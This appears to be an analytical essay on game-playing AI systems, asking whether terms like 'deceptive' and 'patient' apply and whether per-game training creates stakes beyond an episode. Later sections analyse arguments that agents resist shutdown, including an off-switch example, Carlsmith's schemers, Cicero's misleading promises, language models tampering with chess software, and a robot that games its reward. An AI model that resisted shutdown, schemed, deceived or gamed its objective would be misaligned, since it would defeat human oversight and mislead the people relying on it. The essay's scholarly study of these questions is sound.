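Material became level again 17 moves, or about 34 ply, after AlphaZero's pawn sacrifice in "Endgame class". That is far beyond the seventh ply, where Cruz found only weak traces of look-ahead. Stockfish also had real choices along the way. The tests check whether a network's activity contains a particular future move, so researchers must know which move to look for. A slow sacrifice usually has many reasonable continuations, which leaves no single move to test for at the third or seventh ply.

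AlphaZero's policy output didn't always favour such moves either. In "Exactly how to attack", it ranked a quiet bishop move above the pawn advance that AlphaZero chose after searching. These studies therefore give little reason to think that a network alone calculates sacrifices that take thirty moves to bring an advantage.

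## Whether "patient" and "deceptive" are the right words for these systems

Developers of game-playing programs often describe them in mental terms. Perolat and colleagues write that DeepNash chased an 8 with a hidden Scout, "pretending it to be the 10". They explain that they use terms like "deception" and "bluffing" for convenience, describing such play as a human observer naturally might. They also quote von Neumann, who thought real life consisted of bluffing and of "asking yourself what is the other man going to think". DeepNash has no explicit model of the opponent's hidden pieces or thoughts, so it's fair to ask how much of the ordinary meaning of these words applies to it.

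### Three ways to predict a chess computer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three ways to predict what a chess-playing computer will do:

- From the physical stance, one traces the input energy through the machine until it prints a move. This works in principle but would take an absurd amount of calculation.
- From the design stance, one follows the program's instructions and assumes that the machine carries them out correctly.
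- From the intentional stance, one assumes that the machine has certain information and goals, works out the most reasonable move, and predicts that move.

In 1971, Dennett already thought the best chess computers were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. He thought an opponent's best hope was to treat the machine like an intelligent human player.

Such predictions are rough. Dennett later estimated that the intentional stance usually rules out only 90% of legal moves, which would leave three or four in a typical chess position. The stance also works badly when the program is the better player. Spectators did not predict move 37 by asking what AlphaGo ought to play, although assuming that it was trying to win, and was good at it, gave them reason to expect a win. The stance fails when a move results from a bug, so Kasparov would have been mistaken if he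 looked for a reason behind Deep Blue's random rook move.

In 1971 Dennett claimed only that ascribing beliefs and desires to chess computers produces predictions, and that describing them in terms of stored information and goal specifications produces the same ones. He did not claim that the computers really have beliefs and desires. In *True Believers* (1981) he goes further, arguing that any system whose behaviour can be reliably predicted by ascribing beliefs and desires to it is a believer in the fullest sense.

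Dennett does not count a lectern as a system with beliefs and desires. One could say that it wants to stay where it is, but everyone already knew it would do nothing, so the supposed desire adds no predictive power. A thermostat barely qualifies. It acts as if it believed the room was too cold, but the same device could control the water level in a tank, so little ties its internal states to heat. As a system gains more ways to sense and affect its surroundings, it would work in fewer other settings, and we can ascribe more specific beliefs to it.

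By this standard, AlphaZero could have quite specific beliefs about a chess position but hardly any about its opponent, since its network receives no information about who it is playing. Having so few beliefs about its opponent matters more to whether AlphaZero is "deceptive" than to whether it is "patient", because deceiving people involves their beliefs.

### The same moves from a table of answers

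In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block argues that two systems could behave identically even though only one is intelligent. He imagines a machine whose programmers have listed every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side's replies make sense. At each turn, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin like the current one, picks one at random and types its next line. It would always answer sensibly, yet Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster.

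He also gives a chess example in which Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with White against one and Black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. Jones appears to play brilliantly, but the skill belongs to his opponents.

A program that plays dots and boxes from a table of values is a little like Block's machine. An opponent might say, "It gave up two boxes to make me open the next chain," but the program only compares the stored values of the positions it can reach. However, nobody wrote those values by hand. Block accepts that a machine with its own mechanisms for learning could have its own intelligence, so he couldn't dismiss the table as merely reflecting its programmers' intelligence. He might still object that looking up values is too simple a process to count as thought.

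*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies to Block that his machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Behaviour can reveal a great deal. Before anyone had examined KataGo's network for the cause, its losses of large ring-shaped groups showed that it had not learned a general way to judge whether a group is safe.

Dennett separates the claim that mental terms describe a pattern in behaviour from the claim that a matching pattern inside the system produces that behaviour. He considers the first well confirmed and the second an open empirical question.

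Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) explains what makes a pattern real, using pictures made of 900 black or white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Suppose a picture shows five black bars but has nine dots of the wrong colour. A shorter description gives the bars and then lists the nine exceptions, at about 10 bits each. The pattern is real because this shorter description exists, whether or not anyone has found it. If each dot is equally likely to be right or wrong, listing the exceptions takes up all the space saved by describing the bars.

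Describing a chess program in mental terms can shorten an account of its game. Specifying one of 35 legal moves takes about 5.1 bits, but specifying one of four takes only 2. If assuming that the program wants to win reliably narrows the choice to four moves, it saves about 3 bits a move, however the program works internally.

Dennett also thinks that two descriptions of a person's mind can predict equally well and still disagree about particular cases, with no deeper fact to show which is right. This is harder to accept for a program, because researchers can restart it from the same position, change one thing and see what it does. Rival descriptions of the sacrifices, bluffs and promises in these games often predict different results in such experiments.

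### Was the pawn part of a plan?

Dennett once heard a chess programmer say of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful, because opponents could count on chasing the queen around the board, but the program contained no such statement. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, considers what might have been going on inside it:

- The program might consider queen moves last, but demand such aggressive moves that nothing else qualifies early in the game.
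- Good opponents might regularly threaten its knights in ways that only the queen can answer. The goal of drawing out the queen would then be theirs.
- The program might execute an instruction to bring out the queen without representing that instruction to itself, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled without knowing a rule about stretching.

According to Cummins, a belief must be something the system represents, can use as a premise in reasoning, and can reassess in light of evidence.

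AlphaZero's pawn sacrifice in "Endgame class" could involve both represented and unrepresented information. The lines its search examines are represented, and apparently so are the few moves that Leela's network looks ahead in forced positions. The principle that a shut-in king is worth a pawn is more like the instruction about the queen. AlphaZero's network may rate positions as if it believed this principle, without representing it anywhere.

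With a working copy of AlphaZero, researchers could return to the position where it gave up the pawn and let the network choose a move without search. If it gave up the pawn again, its learned evaluation was enough to produce the sacrifice. If only a long search chose the sacrifice, and the preferred line already included the bishop move that later closed the king's last way out, "plan" would be the better description. Researchers could also change the board so that this line failed at the end but the position looked much the same. The program should then keep the pawn if it relies on the line, but still give it up if it relies on how the position looks.

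Leela's slow squeezes can also be explained without patience, by a reward that ignores the length of the game. The same reward can explain Leela's pointless delays in won games, which patience does not explain.

### What a bluff does to an opponent's beliefs

In the usual sense, a deceiver intends to make someone believe something that the deceiver thinks is false. In *AI deception*, their survey that criticised Cicero, Peter Park and colleagues define deception more loosely, as systematically causing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A system can meet this definition without literally having beliefs or goals.

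Pluribus's bluff against Loeliger with an ace and a two can be described as an attempt to make him believe the program had a strong hand, or as the result of a strategy that bets a certain share of weak hands. Kuhn poker shows why a bluff doesn't require a wish to mislead. At equilibrium, bluffing with a jack earns the same as giving up, so a program gains nothing by choosing the bluff on any particular hand.

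It isn't even clear that a balanced bluff causes a false belief. In the simple model of a bluff over three betting rounds, an opponent who knows the player's strategy should estimate the chance of a strong hand as follows:

| After a bet on the | Strong hands | Weak hands | Chance of a strong hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flop | 8 | 19 | 30% |
| Turn | 8 | 10 | 44% |
| River | 8 | 4 | 67% |

If the player is bluffing, each bet moves the opponent's estimate further from the truth about that hand. But the estimate of 67% is still correct as a probability, because two-thirds of the river bets come from strong hands. Whether this counts as deception under the looser definition depends on what "false belief" means, because an opponent who knows the strategy is misled about individual hands but not about how often the player bluffs.

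To test for a wish to mislead, researchers could play Pluribus against one opponent who calls every bet and another who folds to every bet. A player who wanted to mislead people would stop bluffing against the caller and bluff more against the folder. Pluribus has a fixed strategy, so it would bluff equally often against both in the same situations, which favours describing its bluffing in terms of frequencies. Paterson and Sanders's program Patrick raises more against people who fold too much. That better fits a description in terms of wanting to mislead, although a running count of folds could also explain it.

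### Cicero's promise to Russia

Cicero's promises are a harder case, because people relied on what it wrote. It may have promised not to attack Russia so that Russia would be off guard, or it may have replanned as new messages arrived and attacked only when that became the best choice.

A log of Cicero's planned orders could show whether a promise about the current turn was a lie, but not whether a promise of lasting peace was, because Cicero had no plans for later turns. With no plan to keep or break the peace, its promise would be neither sincere nor a lie in the strict sense. Under the looser definition, a regular pattern of such promises could still be deception if they misled people and came from training or search aimed at winning.

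Researchers could test whether Cicero selected false reassurances for their effect by replaying many conversations without the filter that removed messages likely to hurt its expected score. If false reassurances became rarer, the filter had been favouring messages that misled people to Cicero's advantage, which is close to what people mean by deceit. If they remained as common, Cicero was more likely copying what human players write.

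### Tests of agency and goal-directedness

*Discovering Agents* (Zachary Kenton and colleagues, 2022) formalizes a similar idea. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. Suppose the rules of Stratego changed so that a Scout could beat an 8. DeepNash's finished network would have no way to learn this and would probably play much as before, but a new network trained under the changed rules would play differently. Whether DeepNash counts as an agent by this definition therefore depends on whether one includes the training process.

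Patrick Butlin argues in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2023) that systems trained by reinforcement learning can satisfy plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. He adds that systems that also use a model of their environment to search ahead may be able to act for reasons. By this standard, AlphaZero has a stronger claim to acting for reasons than DeepNash, which people call deceptive but which does not search.

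*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses a measure of goal-directedness by MacDermott and colleagues that resembles a numerical version of Dennett's stance. It scores how well one can predict a system's actions by assuming it is pursuing a given goal. A mouse that always takes the best route to some cheese gets the maximum score, and one that wanders at random gets the minimum.

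Rajcic and Søgaard object that the same behaviour can fit several goals, such as winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin. Game researchers can sometimes tell such goals apart. For example, AlphaGo would give up points for a safer win, which is evidence that its goal was not to win by as much as possible.

Their objection about interaction is harder to answer. If one mouse sees another walk away from the cheese, the second mouse may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, the first has to model how the second decides, and the second may also be modelling the first. The calculation quickly becomes intractable. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

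Dennett agrees that we choose which stance to take, but insists that whether it succeeds is an objective fact. His answer works fairly well for games, where the rules and the score are fixed. Two researchers who attribute the same goal to a system and test it against the same moves should get the same result, even if they disagree about what to call it.

A low score could also mean that a system lacks the ability rather than the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore compares a system's performance with what it could achieve by using its capabilities fully. Random performance gets a goal-directedness score of 0, and full use of capabilities gets 1. If random play would earn 20 points, full use would earn 80, and the system earns 65, its goal-directedness score is 45/60, or 0.75. The same comparison could help determine whether the language models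 that broke promises in Diplomacy were betraying other players or were incompetent.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari, based on American case law and philosophical texts, that rates five parts of intent: purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. Cicero might score well on purpose, because it consistently chose orders to improve its expected result, but poorly on temporal commitment, because it replanned so often. A single verdict on whether it "intended" to attack Russia would hide that difference.

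*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that claims that AI systems scheme deliberately are hard to interpret without clear hypotheses, controls or evidence about internal mechanisms. The same caution applies to DeepNash's bluffs, which its developers published as selected examples.

### Literal terms, shorthand and misleading ones

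Some of these words are literally true of the programs. A poker bluff is a bet made with a weak hand that the player would also make with a strong one. Pluribus makes such bets, so it bluffs in this sense however it works internally. On Dennett's view, it's also literally true that AlphaZero wants to win, because that description predicts its behaviour so well.

Other words, such as "creativity", are useful shorthand for a process that someone can explain. In an interview reproduced by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver says AlphaGo showed creativity. He explains that during self-play the system constantly tries new ideas and keeps the ones that work, so millions of small discoveries can add up to something people didn't know. Anyone who doubts that this is creativity can use his explanation instead of the word.

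"Patient" can misleadingly suggest that a player is resisting temptation, but nothing in AlphaZero's training made keeping a pawn tempting. "Undiscounted" describes the training more accurately.

"Deceptive" is more misleading for Pluribus than for Cicero. Pluribus's bluffs can work even against opponents who know how often it bluffs, but Cicero's reassurance to England depended on England not knowing about Cicero's arrangement with Germany.

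## Why a game-playing agent has no stake beyond the final move

AlphaZero can wait 17 moves to win back a pawn, but its training gave it no reason to lose one game so that the next would be easier. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Training scores each game separately.
2. Training makes a move more likely if it led to a better result in that game. Later games don't affect the credit a move gets.
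3. The agent's only actions are moves. AlphaZero can't choose its opponent, put off the next game or change its own training.
4. AlphaZero's network receives the recent positions of the current game and no information about any other game.

Nothing in this process selects for caring about the next game. The same is true of other programs trained by scoring one game or one poker hand at a time.

### Throwing the first game of a match

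Suppose an agent plays two games against a stronger opponent and normally has a 40% chance of winning each. If the agent deliberately loses the first, the opponent becomes careless, and the agent's chance of winning the second rises to 90%. A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0.

| In game one, the agent | Expected score, game one | Expected score, game two | Credit if training scores each game | Credit if training scores the match |
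|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays to win | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Throws the game | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

If training scores each game separately, deliberately losing the first earns the agent 0 instead of 0.4. The better chance of winning game two doesn't make up for this, because only the moves in game two get credit for it. An agent that has learned fully from these scores never loses game one on purpose, however easy that would make game two. If training scores the whole match, losing the first game on purpose earns 0.9 instead of 0.8, and an agent that tries it often enough may learn to do it.

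Even then, throwing the first game helps only if it raises the agent's chance of winning the second above 80%. An agent that normally wins more than half its games could never gain this way, because even a certain win in the second game would not make up for the first loss.

In a poker session, a wild bluff might cost $100 on average but lead opponents to pay an extra $30 on each of the next ten strong hands. The bluffer gains $200 over the session, but training that scores each hand separately counts only the $100 loss. Pluribus played a fixed strategy and had no reason to bluff for later gains. Likewise, a Diplomacy agent that breaks a contract late in a game faces no damage to its reputation in the next one.

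In Ataraxos's series against Pim Niemeijer, Niemeijer could adapt between games and Ataraxos could not. Sokota and colleagues report that Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, called this a large handicap. Ataraxos also had no incentive to save a bluff for a later game or to lose a game to mislead Niemeijer. It still won the series, so a program can be superhuman over 20 games while playing each as if it were the only one.

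### Games that share a clock

Scoring several games together changes an agent's play only if something connects them. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Marcus Hutter (2000) analyses an ideal agent that maximises its total reward over many games. If the games are independent and their number is fixed, this agent plays each one exactly as it would play a single game. The two-game match is different because the opponent's carelessness carries over.

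Games also become connected if the total number of moves is fixed instead of the number of games. Hutter points out that the better player then tries to keep games short, to fit in more wins, while the weaker player drags them out. The better player may prefer a quick draw to a long win.

Suppose an agent averages half a point per 40-move game, or 0.0125 points a move, counting a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. It can win its current game in 100 more moves or agree to a draw now. The win is worth 1 point, but the draw frees 100 moves for later games, worth 1.25 points on average, so the agent should take the draw. Leela's pointless delays in won games are what one would expect when a long game doesn't reduce the points an agent can score in later games.

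### No preference, or a preference trained away

Because games in AlphaZero's training are independent, its moves can't show whether its goal extends beyond the current game. A program with the goal of winning only the current game would play the same moves and get the same scores as one with the goal of winning as many games as possible. Training therefore neither favours nor penalises a goal that includes later games.

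If the agent sometimes had a chance to throw a game for later benefit and scored 0 whenever it did, training would penalise throwing games. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) make a similar distinction about content recommendation systems in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. A system with no incentive to change people's preferences may still change them by accident, so it differs from a system with an incentive to keep them as they are.

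AlphaZero has no information about later games and no actions aimed at them. This is a stronger reason to doubt that it cares about those games than its scoring is, since the scoring alone doesn't rule out such a concern. Its network could in principle contain one, but it would not affect any move.

### Omohundro's chess robot

By contrast, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in a 2008 talk (*AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro 2009) that a chess robot will resist being turned off unless its makers design it very carefully, and that it will also try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. A robot that is off can't play chess, so being turned off is a very bad outcome by its own values. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), published on his website, he adds that the robot would also resist being changed to play draughts as well, because it would then play less chess.

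The argument holds only if the robot can act in the world as well as on the board, can predict what those actions will lead to, and has a goal that covers all its future games. AlphaZero meets none of these conditions, because its only actions are legal moves, its search predicts only the game, and its training scored each game separately.

Omohundro was describing "sufficiently powerful" systems, not the chess programs of 2008. He expected learning and self-improvement to push almost all such systems towards the same design, whatever they were built from. AlphaZero and Leela show that a program can become far stronger than any person at chess without the abilities he assumes, but they don't show what a system with those abilities would do.

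Scoring each game separately would remove only part of the danger, because the agent can still have a stake in finishing the current game. Suppose an agent would win 80% of its games if left running, but someone switches it off partway through one game in ten, and training counts those games as losses. Its expected score is 0.72. If it could also disable the switch, doing so would raise the score to 0.80, and training would favour it. Once the game was over, the agent would have no reason to disable it.

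*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), from a research project at Utrecht University, raises a more fundamental objection to Omohundro's argument. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the possibilities its designers let it search, so more computing power would not lead it to consider anything outside chess. Replying that designers might widen the search to include the outside world assumes the conclusion, on this view. For example, someone who teaches chess to a military drone that can identify and kill people shouldn't be surprised when it kills its opponent.

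This is a good argument against fearing an ordinary chess program, but it mostly doesn't apply to Omohundro's robot, because he assumed the robot could act in the world. The two sides may agree about both machines and disagree mainly about which one people are likely to build.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter notes that an agent that plays by controlling a robotic arm could move the wrong piece or knock pieces over. He suggests counting illegal moves as losses. That works for a toppled king only because someone detects the illegal move and scores it.

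In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell makes an argument similar to Omohundro's, using the example of a robot whose task is to fetch coffee. Even without a survival instinct, the robot has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee if it is off. Russell's remedy is to make the machine uncertain about what people want. If someone reaches for the switch, that is evidence that the machine was about to do something they don't want, which gives it a reason to let them switch it off. Unlike scoring each task separately, this addresses the machine's stake in finishing a task.

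### When training carries something over

Krueger and colleagues tested whether training can reward behaviour across a boundary that its designers meant to keep. Their agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous choice. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on what it does now and what it did last time:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
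| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | +0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by half a point but lowers the next step's reward by a full point. An agent that always defects therefore averages −0.5, and one that always cooperates averages 0. The discount factor was 0, so training credited each choice only with its immediate reward. Each step was in effect a separate episode, and the agent was supposed to learn to defect.

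With a basic learning algorithm, the agent almost never cooperated. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains several agents side by side and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With this addition, agents often learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with frequent replacement.

The researchers ranked the agents by their reward at the last step of each interval. An agent that had been cooperating scored 0 at that step, and one that had been defecting scored −0.5. Copying therefore favoured cooperators, even though the reward was unchanged and learning between rounds of copying favoured defecting.

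Another common algorithm, Q-learning, sometimes produced cooperation without any population. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. Q-learning keeps an estimate of the average reward for each action. When the agent mostly cooperates, its cooperative choices usually follow other cooperative ones and earn 0, and when it mostly defects, its defections usually follow other defections and earn −0.5. The two estimates can therefore end up nearly equal, which hides the immediate advantage of defecting.

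The researchers largely prevented cooperation by moving the agents between copies of the game after every step, so that the benefit of cooperating went to a different agent. The agents still cooperated in up to 20% of choices when the population had only ten agents and replacement occurred after every step. This method did not work well in a larger simulation of news recommendation.

The experiment is good evidence that a discount of 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. It is weak evidence about how often agents trained this way act for later reward in practice, because the researchers designed the test to make any incentive to do so easy to detect, and the agent's whole policy was a single number. Game training also usually lacks the link between steps that made cooperation rewarding in the experiment. In Ataraxos's training, for example, each game of Stratego starts from a newly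 sampled arrangement of the pieces.

### Whether league training could do the same

In AlphaStar's league, results do carry over from one game to the next, because they determine which opponents an agent meets. With p = 2 in the matchmaking formula, an opponent that a main agent beats 90% of the time has a weight of 0.01. If the agent deliberately won only half of those games, the weight would rise to 0.25, and the agent would meet that opponent far more often.

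Throwing games to raise the weight would benefit the agent only if it then started winning, which would lower the weight again. Each thrown game would also count as a loss in its own training. The league would resemble Krueger's experiment more closely if it also replaced weak agents with copies of strong ones.

In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) describes a training scheme that he credits to Mark Xu. A thousand StarCraft agents play 100 games each, learning as they go, and the designers keep the one that does best in the last game. This final selection would favour agents that sacrifice earlier games if doing so helped them in the last one. Carlsmith adds that this pressure may be much weaker than the pressure from ordinary training, which adjusts the agent throughout all 100 games.

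League training could therefore reward sacrifices across games, but there is little reason to think AlphaStar's did. Researchers could test this directly by building a small league in which agents benefit from throwing games, training agents with and without copying, and counting how many games they throw.

### Beyond-episode goals

Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode" that are easy to confuse. The intuitive episode is the unit designers find natural, such as a game of chess. The incentivised episode is the period over which training directly penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If designers call each game an episode but score a two-game match as a whole, the intuitive episode is one game and the incentivised episode is two. In Krueger's experiment, population-based training lengthened the incentivised episode without anyone redefining the intuitive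 one.

Carlsmith uses "beyond-episode goal" to mean a goal that extends past the incentivised episode. Training can produce such a goal without directly rewarding it. He imagines a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. It might learn the goal of collecting as many coins as possible over all time, if that goal earned the same score in training.

He gives reasons on both sides. Goals don't come with a time limit by default, and someone who wants to solve a maths problem doesn't stop caring when the allotted five minutes are up. But training penalises a long-term goal whenever it leads the model to give up reward within the episode. Designers can also create such situations on purpose, by offering the model a choice between fewer coins now and more later, and training it not to wait. In the two-game match, they could let an agent lose game one on purpose and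 give the agent a score of 0 if it does.

Carlsmith warns that this method is less reliable once a model understands it is in training. A model with a long-term goal might then turn down the offer to keep training from changing that goal. He calls a model a schemer if it seeks high reward during training to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. A schemer must know about the training process and expect to have influence after the episode. A network that receives only chess positions has no information about either.

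Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026, refines the idea of an episode, defining it as the set of actions that share reward with the current action. By this definition, all of AlphaZero's moves for one side in a game belong to the same episode. The actions of OpenAI Five's five heroes also formed one episode by the end of training, when the heroes shared every reward equally.

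Redwood Research also argues that a model might pursue only the return credited to its current action, rather than the return for the whole episode. AlphaZero's games couldn't show the difference, because every move in a game gets the same final result. When training gives rewards at several moments, different actions get different returns, so the two aims can lead to different behaviour.

Another 2026 reply, *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, considers near-future AI models that pursue reward for its own sake. It gives a 55% chance that they care only about reward in the current episode and a 45% chance that they care about reward beyond it. The 45% includes a 25% chance that they would behave strategically in training to protect that goal. These figures are judgements rather than measurements, and don't cover programs that only play board games.

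The article's main argument does apply to games, however. According to the article, training works against concern for other episodes only when episodes interact, and self-play is one kind of multi-agent training that could create this pressure. In chess, one copy's +1 is the other copy's −1, so the total is always 0. A copy that cared equally about both sides' rewards would have no reason to win, and training would push it towards trying to win. Self-play therefore trains against that kind of unselfishness, but not against caring about one's own later games, since in ordinary self-play that never conflicts with winning the current one.

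## What carries over from games to tasks without fixed rules or a known end

Because game-playing programs learned to give up pieces, chips and territory for a later result, it is tempting to infer that trained agents can, or will, defer a payoff in other work too. A purchasing agent might accept worse prices this year to secure a supplier for the next. An agent with aims of its own might behave well for months to earn wider access. The inference combines three claims:

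1. Training on results can produce an agent that gives something up now for a much later gain, outside games as well as in them.
2. Agents will learn this readily, without the special conditions that games offer.
3. Agents will have a motive to use the ability for ends that lie beyond the task.

The learning rules behind AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and DeepNash are not specific to games. They need observations, actions and rewards, which a power station can also provide. Dharna and colleagues list data centres, fusion plasma and high-altitude balloons among the systems that reinforcement learning agents have controlled. These examples make it hard to argue that the method works only in games, but they don't show how often such agents accept an early loss.

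### The conditions that games supplied

The second claim is harder to support, because the game systems learned under conditions that most work lacks.

| System | Exact simulator | Experience in training | Closed set of actions | Unambiguous score | Certain end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Yes | 44 million games of chess | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pluribus | Yes | Eight days of self-play | Yes | Yes | Yes |
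| OpenAI Five | Yes | Ten months of self-play | Yes | Yes, plus rewards for events on the way | Yes, at no fixed time |
| AlphaStar | Yes | 971,000 human games, then 44 days of league play | Yes | Yes, plus rewards for following human strategies | Yes, at no fixed time |
| DeepNash | Yes | 5.5 billion games | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ataraxos | Yes | About 160 million games | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generals.io agent | Yes | Seven days of self-play | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a limit of 2,048 turns |
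| Cicero | Of the board, not of people | About 125,000 human games, plus self-play | For orders, not for messages | Yes | Yes |

The Generals.io agent had nearly ideal conditions. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 ranked games in their simulator, and every square matched the real game on every turn. With random moves, the simulator advances more than 40 million turns a second on one graphics processor, which is over 50,000 average-length games a second.

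The speed of attempts matters because an untrained agent has to reach a delayed payoff by chance before it can learn from it. Suppose the payoff requires three right choices, and the agent makes each of them one time in ten. It succeeds, on average, once in 1,000 attempts. At 1,000 games a second, that is one success every second. If each attempt is a project that takes a day, 100 agents working in parallel would need ten days to produce one success.

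Some agents start with human examples. AlphaStar first learned from human games, and the text used to train language models contains many examples of people investing, saving and bluffing. A language model may therefore learn to defer a payoff without first discovering a delayed payoff by trial and error. If so, the game systems are weak evidence of how easily it learned to do this.

### Taking the conditions away

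Cicero had no exact simulator of the other players, which is why self-play alone was not enough for it.

A system that isn't limited to a fixed set of actions may find ways to win outside the rules of the game. Some language models, told to win at chess, interfered with the game's software instead of playing on. AlphaZero could not have done this because it could choose only legal moves.

Outside games, the score is often a stand-in for what people want. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for reducing visible clutter, so it hides things in the wrong cupboards.

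Even a clear score can be hard to learn from when the result depends on conversation. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues trained models on six games with secret roles, such as Werewolf and Avalon (*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, 2026). One model learned while the other players stayed fixed, and its reward was 1 if its side won and 0 otherwise. In Werewolf the average reward peaked at about 0.88 but ended at about 0.38. In Avalon it rose only from about 0.23 to 0.39.

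The researchers then rewarded models directly for working out from a transcript which side each player was on. One model's accuracy in Avalon rose from about 55% to 78%. Winning or losing a game gives little information about which remark helped, so credit assignment is probably the main difficulty. The models were small, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and larger models or longer training might do better when only wins are rewarded.

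When a task has no known end, designers have to choose when to stop counting rewards. Straka and colleagues stopped games after 2,048 turns and gave both sides 0, which mattered little because most games ended well before that. An agent that manages a forest, trained in ten-year episodes, would receive no reward for trees that mature in 30 years unless a value function estimated their worth at the cut-off. OpenAI Five also relied on such estimates, but its training kept correcting them with results from later in the same games. The forest agent would have no such correction if no training run reached year 30.

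### When the board changes

A human chess player who starts without a knight still knows how to play, but Leela needed separately trained networks for such games. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones shows that a network can fail on unfamiliar positions even when the rules stay the same.

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) cites a similar finding about OthelloGPT, a network trained on records of the board game Othello. The network kept track of the board and the legal moves but didn't generalise to the board's symmetries. Rotating an Othello board doesn't change who is winning, so the rotation wouldn't confuse a player who understood the game in general terms.

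AlphaZero used the same training procedure for chess, shogi and Go, but learned each game separately. This supports the claim that agents can be trained to pursue delayed payoffs in other tasks, but not the claim that an agent trained on one task will pursue them in another.

### Language models trained on small games

Language models are a better test because the same model can play a game and then attempt a different kind of task. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models by self-play on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. One model played both sides, and its only feedback was the final result. They then tested it on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics. None of the benchmark problems had been used in training.

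The controls are fairly good. A second group of models, trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model, improved less on average. Training against random opponents made performance collapse. Training against a fixed opponent, one of Google's Gemini models, raised the win rate against it from 0% to 62.5% but improved reasoning less than self-play did.

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stratagem* that rewarding a model for the final result reinforces game-specific rules of thumb as much as reasoning that would be useful elsewhere. Their method multiplies the credit for a game by a score for how general the model's written reasoning was, and adds a smaller reward for reasoning that develops from turn to turn. GPT-4 scores the reasoning on both measures. A remark such as "King beats Queen" scores low for generality, while listing the cases and computing an expected value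 scores high.

In *GlyphBench* (2026), Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues used many more games. They trained one model on 100 games and puzzles, and trained copies on mathematics and on code for comparison. They tested the models on 3,100 problems from *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of automatically checked reasoning tasks.

| Study | Starting model | Before | After game training | Comparison |
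|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 44.5% | 39.7% (imitation) |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.9% | 25.0% (imitation) |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 61.8% | 58.3% (imitation) |
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.1% | 43.3% | 37.5% (SPIRAL, run again) |
| Creus Castanyer and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | 56.0% | 63.5% | 62.3% (mathematics), 59.0% (code) |

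Feng and colleagues' figures are averages over the eight benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used. When Feng and colleagues ran SPIRAL's code, the average rose by 4.4 points instead of 10.5, and the score on one mathematics competition fell from 50% to 45%. Their own method did better, but GPT-4 was rewarding it for reasoning that resembles mathematics, so its result is weaker evidence of what models learn from winning games.

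Creus Castanyer and colleagues found that training on games led to a score 1.19 points higher than training on mathematics (95% interval 0.38 to 2.02). The interval accounts for the choice of problems but not for random variation between training runs, so games and mathematics may be about equally useful here.

Training on games may improve a model at other tasks even if it doesn't master the games. In *REASONING GYM*'s experiments, models trained on its games category soon stopped improving at the games but gained 21.8% on algebra.

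### How much of the gain is real

Part of these gains may come from where a model writes its answer. Evaluation programs often look for the answer in a marked box and may count a right answer as wrong if the box is missing. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, rescored four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models from before and after training on mathematics. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the average gain was 22.5 points with the usual programs but 4.0 points with one that also accepted answers in the running text. In a pair of larger models, almost none of the gain came from format.

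SPIRAL's models wrote their moves in such a box, so game training could have had the same effect. Two of the starting models in the table were already tuned and presumably had less to learn about format. They gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points, although Llama, at 23.9%, had plenty of room to improve. But *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) reports a control that rewarded only the right format and didn't raise the average score on other tests. Lyu's method needs only stored answers, so someone could use it to check SPIRAL's results without retraining any models.

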